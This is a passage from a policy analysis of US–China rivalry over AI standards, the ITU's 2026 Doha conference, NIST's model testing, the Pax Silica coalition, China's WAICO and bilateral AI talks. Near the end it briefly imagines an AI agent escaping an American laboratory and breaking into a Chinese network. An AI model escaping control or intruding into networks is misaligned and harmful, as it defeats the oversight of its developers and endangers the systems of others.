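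This reassurance has limits. Western engineers fought New IP because it threatened something they already ran, but a surveillance standard for cities that don't yet have cameras threatens no incumbent and attracts less opposition. China has also made AI standards a priority. According to ANSI, China's July 2025 plan calls for faster work through the ITU, ISO and IEC on standards for security, industrial uses and ethics, and for a unified system of standards for computing power.

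Some of the most important AI standards come from outside all three organisations. No national body voted on the Model Context Protocol, for example, which lets AI models connect to other software. It began at the American company Anthropic in 2024, and developers adopted it within months. Anthropic gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025.

### A Chinese proposal on testing models

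In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, launched an "International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems" at the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues report that it invites organisations worldwide to pool their testing capabilities and benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for comparing models. An ITU study group on multimedia held a workshop on its own benchmarking work at the same summit.

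Evaluation is a sensible place to seek influence because whoever picks the test questions helps decide what counts as a capable or safe model. A benchmark that scores politically sensitive answers could favour models that follow Chinese censorship rules, though there is no public evidence that the initiative does this. So far it is only an invitation and lacks the standing of an ITU standard. To gain that standing, its organisers would have to submit drafts to an ITU study group and win the other members' approval.

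American companies also have a way into the ITU. In July the ITU set up an AI for Good Global Commission that brings heads of state together with executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, among others. A seat gives a company access to governments, but the commission does not write standards.

### What the United States has done

The Trump administration inherited a strategy on standards for critical technologies, including AI, that the Biden administration had published in May 2023. Its four aims were more research, wider participation, a trained workforce and a fair process, and it kept the American tradition that companies lead and the government helps. In July 2024 NIST published a plan for global engagement on AI standards, which sorted topics by how ready they were for standardization. The plan listed terminology, methods of measurement and ways to trace the origin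 of digital content among the most urgent. Other topics needed more research first, because a standard written too early can entrench a bad method.

Washington had also learned that its own trade restrictions could weaken the US position in standards bodies. After the government put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, some American companies stopped joining standards meetings that Huawei attended because they feared sharing technology illegally. The Commerce Department had to issue a rule in 2020 to bring them back, and it widened the rule in 2022.

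Under Trump, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works on standards, serves as the industry's main contact in government, tests American and foreign models for security risks, and is supposed to help resist foreign regulation that burdens American companies. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones.

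NIST, the center's parent agency, has tried to speed up the writing of standards. In 2025 it began a pilot in which it gathers public comments, writes a fairly complete "zero draft" and gives it to a standards organisation. The first topics were documentation of models and datasets, and testing of AI systems. This addresses a weakness, since companies that arrive with a finished draft tend to shape the resulting standard. In February 2026 the center added an initiative on standards for AI agents, covering security, identity and how agents work with other software.

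The future of the testing work is less certain. In May 2026 the center agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, as it had with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. But Tanner and colleagues point out that Trump's executive order of 2 June put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of early access to advanced models and gave NIST only an advisory role. The process for deciding which models the order covers is classified. Methods that stay inside security agencies cannot become international standards, so the order may leave more room for the Chinese initiative on evaluation.

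Staffing is another problem. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees in early 2025, and others accepted offers to leave. The White House then proposed cutting the agency's budget by $325 million, but Congress did not accept the cut. The State Department sent layoff notices to more than 1,300 people on 11 July 2025, twelve days before the Action Plan asked it to do more in international bodies. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council warned that many of the department's at-risk staff had deep knowledge of these forums and relationships within them. A government can partly make up for lost staff by sending company experts to study groups, but only its own delegates can use the state's right to block a text that affects policy.

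### Doha, November 2026

The ITU's member states meet every four years to choose its leaders, its budget and the topics it will study, as the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) explains. At their meeting in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, they re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the United States' preferred candidate, as secretary-general. She had no challenger, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*, and won 164 of 173 votes. In 2022 she won 139 of 172 against a Russian candidate.

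That is a clear diplomatic success, but it does not give Washington control of the ITU's standards, because the secretary-general runs the organisation but has no vote in study groups. The limits of the post were already clear when New IP failed under Zhao.

China did well in the other elections. China Radio International reported that China had kept its seat on the ITU Council, the 48-member group that oversees the organisation between conferences, and that a Chinese candidate had won another term on the board that applies the rules for radio frequencies. Shanghai will host the 2027 conference on those rules.

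On AI, the American delegation arrived with a proposal to rewrite a text that its predecessors had helped to create.

| Conference | American proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bucharest, 2022 | With Canada: a first resolution on AI and telecommunications | Resolution 214, which combined it with a European draft |
| New Delhi, 2024 | With Australia and Canada: a resolution on AI standards "in support of" telecommunications | Resolution 101, under nearly the same title |
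| Doha, 2026 | Alone: a rewrite of Resolution 214 that would bar work on AI governance | Agreement to expand the ITU's AI work; full text not public |

The earlier approach had limited what the ITU could do. ITU (2024) lists a State Department official as the contact for the New Delhi draft, which tied AI standards to telecommunications and so kept the ITU away from AI in general. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), a regional group, has proposed a resolution that instead emphasizes standards to ensure AI "safety and trustworthiness" in telecommunications. APT's *New Res (AI)* lists a lead contact with a China Telecom address and assisting contacts from India, Malaysia and Iran.

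The American proposal for Doha was much blunter. It would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout Resolution 214, removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a critical article by the telecoms consultant Anthony Rutkowski. The new term came from Trump, who had announced it in his UN speech in September. ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026) reports that within hours an official in the State Department's bureau for international organisations told staff to use it in all documents and positions. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, a description that does not fit software that manages phone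 networks.

Five other proposals competed with the American one. They came from African states, Arab states, Europe, Australia, and China jointly with India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski called all five modest. One of China's two partners was a frequent rival. The United States asked for large changes without any co-sponsors, although it had them in 2022 and 2024.

*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the conference agreed to promote "secure and interoperable" uses of AI, support international AI standards, and help developing countries build skills. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, only authorised users can read the provisional text of the decisions, so the public cannot yet tell whether it includes the American limits on governance and ethics.

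The summary does not mention AI governance, regulation or ethics, which suits Washington, and its promises on skills match what Chinese diplomats ask for at the UN. Its commitment to more standards work is likely to matter most in practice, because it will create new drafts in study groups where Chinese companies are already among the most active members. The United States will influence those drafts only if its engineers and officials attend the meetings.

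## The US-led coalition, China's rival organisation and the choices of allies

The Action Plan also includes a way to spread American technology and standards without winning votes in international organisations. The White House wants American companies to export the full AI "stack", which runs from chips and models to the programs built on them and the technical standards they follow. The offer is open to any country "willing to join America's AI alliance". A government that buys the full stack also adopts the American standards, regardless of what an ITU study group decides. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition that comes close to such an alliance. China launched a competitor, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2026.

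### Selling the stack, matching the controls

Trump started the export programme with one of the three executive orders he signed alongside the Action Plan. Companies form a consortium and propose a package to the Commerce Department. A package might combine one firm's chips and another's model with software for hospitals or tax offices. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

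The Commerce Department asked for public comments on the programme in October 2025. Four months later, Kratsios went to the New Delhi summit with senior State and Commerce officials to promote American AI exports, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). It is unclear how many complete packages have reached a foreign buyer. American chips sell well abroad, but some of the largest deals predate the programme. For example, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a giant data centre campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, two months before the Action Plan.

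The White House also wants partners to match US controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and not to fill orders that American firms must refuse. If governments decline, the Action Plan recommends using tariffs and the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington require a licence for goods made abroad with American technology. Countries in the alliance would get access to American AI but give up some of their sales to China.

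### Pax Silica

The first governments signed the Pax Silica declaration on 12 December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, leads the initiative. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, he said the United States had to make American-led systems "the global default".

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is much milder than that and is not binding. It states what its signatories "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "intend". They want to reduce "excessive dependencies", coordinate against dumping and overcapacity, and protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". These are standard complaints about Chinese industrial policy, but the text never names China. It sets up no secretariat or voting procedure and does not stop signatories from joining other groups.

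Ten members joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. They were five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, the EU and Kazakhstan. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The Netherlands matters because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

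American diplomats were supposed to argue for innovation under the governance passage, but they had no text to offer until the June summit produced one. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the United States and 34 others support "pro-innovation regulation", private investment and cooperation on energy, minerals and chips. They also plan to look for ways to export "our AI stack" together, which nominally gives partners a role as sellers. The statement does not mention safety or human rights. It is much closer to Washington's own views than the American resolution at the UN in 2024, but has far fewer governments behind it than the resolution, which had 123 co-sponsors.

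Pax Silica has had much less money than its aims require. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund and hoped private and sovereign investors would add more. Bureaucracy Times, a small online publication, could not establish in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent.

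The most concrete project is a cargo-checking system that will start in Panama. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for it. Software would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, give each shipment a risk score, and let trusted shippers through faster. The system could speed up trade in chips and minerals. It could also help the United States catch smuggled chips, which may be the main reason Washington wants it.

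Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America supports the initiative but had seen few tangible results by August 2026. His paper *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists a training scheme with Stanford University, the Panama project and a planned industrial park in the Philippines that private partners had yet to commit to. It also records the complaint that Canada and Mexico, two of the closest US trading partners, are not members.

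A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026, when the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration and proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the nine as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The EU and its members did not sign. The State Department had called the meeting a founders' retreat, so their absence may reflect who was invited more than any disagreement.

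### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in Shanghai in July 2025, the same week the Action Plan appeared. A year later 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement to establish it. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives WAICO's stated purpose as promoting cooperation and "global governance on AI" so that the technology is beneficial, safe and fair. China also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years.

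The two organisations therefore serve different purposes. Pax Silica deals with the supply of chips, minerals and models, and its members are mostly rich countries or useful suppliers. WAICO's mandate includes governance, and it recruits mainly in the developing world. China presents WAICO as an open alternative to an exclusive American club.

No Western country and few African ones signed the agreement. That is a weak start for an organisation that claims to speak for poorer countries, since Africa has more of them than any other continent. At the Brookings discussion in July, some participants called the launch an exercise in "optics" with no clear commitments. They thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, than through diplomacy. The training offer is real but small, at 1,000 places a year for the whole developing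 world if spread evenly over five years.

Access to China's open models may also narrow. In August, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to a Reuters story carried by ChinaTechNews, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026).

### Kazakhstan and the letter

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO in July. In August Reuters knew of no other country in both.

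Kazakhstan borders China and Russia, sells minerals to any paying buyer, and has long tried to stay on good terms with every large power. This probably explains why it joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Pax Silica offers it American investment in mining. Joining WAICO is little burden and pleases China, which buys much of what Kazakhstan exports. The Pax Silica declaration does not restrict other memberships, so joining both broke no rule.

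Washington had presented Kazakhstan's entry, the first by a Central Asian country, as a success, so the country's membership of WAICO was embarrassing. The State Department drafted a letter telling partners that they could not belong to both. The draft included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and described signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment incompatible with "duplicative initiatives". An American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways", though the draft did not name China.

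The department addressed the draft letter to all 35 signatories of the June statement on AI. At least 11 of them had not joined Pax Silica, so the letter would have held them to a declaration they had never signed. It would also have wrongly implied that the declaration contained an exclusive commitment. Governments that joined because the declaration was vague could reasonably have felt misled.

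The threat to expel Kazakhstan was weak in any case. The United States wants its minerals because China dominates the supply of many of them and has restricted exports during trade disputes. Expelling Kazakhstan for joining a Chinese organisation would push those minerals towards China.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied on 19 August that every country had the right to choose partners according to its "national conditions and development needs", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). Global Times called the American demand coercive and predicted two separate sets of AI standards. Beijing could easily argue for free choice because WAICO had attracted no close American ally that China might have had to share with the United States.

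It is not publicly known whether the State Department sent the letter, so any effect it had is also unknown. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did Germany or the Netherlands, which are not in WAICO.

### What allied governments have done

Allies have responded to the Action Plan mainly through agreements and votes. Their positions in mid-2025 show where each government started, though they were not responses to the plan.

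| Government | Position by summer 2025 | Later actions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Refused to pause its AI Act | Promised to buy US chips; joined Pax Silica in June 2026; backed the UN scientific panel's work in July |
| Britain | Had refused, like the US, to sign the Paris summit statement | Signed a technology agreement with the US in September 2025; joined Pax Silica |
| Japan | Had passed a light AI law without penalties | Signed a technology agreement with the US in October 2025; joined Pax Silica |
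| South Korea | Had passed a broad AI law, to take effect in January 2026 | Signed a technology agreement with the US in October 2025; joined Pax Silica |
| India | Had signed a BRICS statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance | Joined Pax Silica in February 2026; made a joint ITU proposal with China in November |

The EU has moved furthest towards Washington. In early July 2025 a European Commission spokesman said there would be "no pause" in applying the AI Act. Seven weeks later, in a joint trade statement, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and align its technology security rules with American ones. It later deferred part of the AI Act, partly because European standards were late.

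The EU also remains engaged with the UN. Ten days after the EU joined Pax Silica, Commission official Roberto Viola told the Global Dialogue in Geneva that AI governance needed a credible and independent scientific baseline, and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU evidently treats supply chains and governance as separate subjects, and is willing to use an American forum for the first and a UN forum for the second.

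Japan's position is similar but involves less strain. In *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described Pax Silica as cooperation among like-minded countries to strengthen AI supply chains and said that Japan placed "great importance" on economic security. Japan also has a stake in voluntary codes because it started the G7's Hiroshima Process.

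South Korea kept its AI law while joining a coalition that would later promote light regulation. Britain was already close to the American view on regulation but still faced American pressure. In December 2025, the month Pax Silica began, Washington reportedly suspended its technology agreement with Britain during a trade dispute.

India has kept the most options open. Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that India signed the declaration on the sidelines of its own AI summit. Nine months later it signed the San Francisco Declaration and, in the same month, backed a joint proposal with China and Viet Nam on the ITU's AI work. The draft letter would not have caught this because India is not in WAICO, and membership lists are a poor guide to how a country votes or whose drafts it supports.

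### Customers or partners

Six days after the Action Plan appeared, Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argued that the plan treated the rest of the world as a market that either the United States or China would supply. The British think tank compared the plan's export packages to Microsoft Office, which customers found hard to leave once they depended on it. But Chatham House saw an opportunity for countries like Britain in the plan's support for open American models, which they could adapt and run themselves.

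Pax Silica partly answers this criticism. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands make things that American chip companies cannot do without, so they have bargaining power that countries that are only customers lack.

Events in 2026 made dependence on American models look riskier. The US government delayed the release of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, and by July many Pax Silica signatories wanted assurances that they would keep their access to the most advanced American models. Tanner and colleagues also report that several companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. An open-weight model has an advantage here because its developer cannot switch off a copy someone has already downloaded. The White House may have good security reasons to delay a model, but each delay weakens its case for allies to rely on American AI.

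In September 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for a course independent of both the United States and China. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the EU among the coalition's members, but not France. In New Delhi, the White House had already answered such appeals by promoting American technology as the way to "real AI sovereignty". That phrase fairly describes a country that runs an open model on chips it owns, but not one that rents access to a model on an American company's servers.

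### Talking to China directly

While some American officials were drafting a letter against joining Chinese initiatives, others were preparing for talks with China. Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. These were the first of Trump's presidency, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Negotiators met in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington.

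At that summit, besides the regular dialogue on AI and the channel for AI incidents, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

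On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a wider agenda in which he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would be notable because Chinese institutions are also trying to shape testing methods through the ITU.

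Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not explain what counts as a major operation or how either side would check that the other was complying. At the meeting, Trump still opposed global rules on AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

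The modest results so far are a dialogue, an alert channel and a principle about weapons, none of which limits what either country may build. They could still help in an emergency, for example if an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese network, and Beijing had to decide within hours whether it was under attack.

A defender of American policy could argue that the United States can hold these talks and still ask others to take sides. It negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union without expecting its NATO allies to join the Warsaw Pact. Talking to a rival about accidents does not mean depending on it for minerals or chips. The two governments with the most powerful AI also have particular reasons to talk to each other.

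That defence works better for the incident channel than for the rest of the policy. WAICO is not a military alliance, and its stated aims of safe and beneficial AI overlap with the subjects that Bessent wants to discuss with China. The United States also lets China buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, under licence, while asking partners to give up their own sales. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again to cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Countries that host those centres will probably lose some business, and they took no part in the Shenzhen talks.
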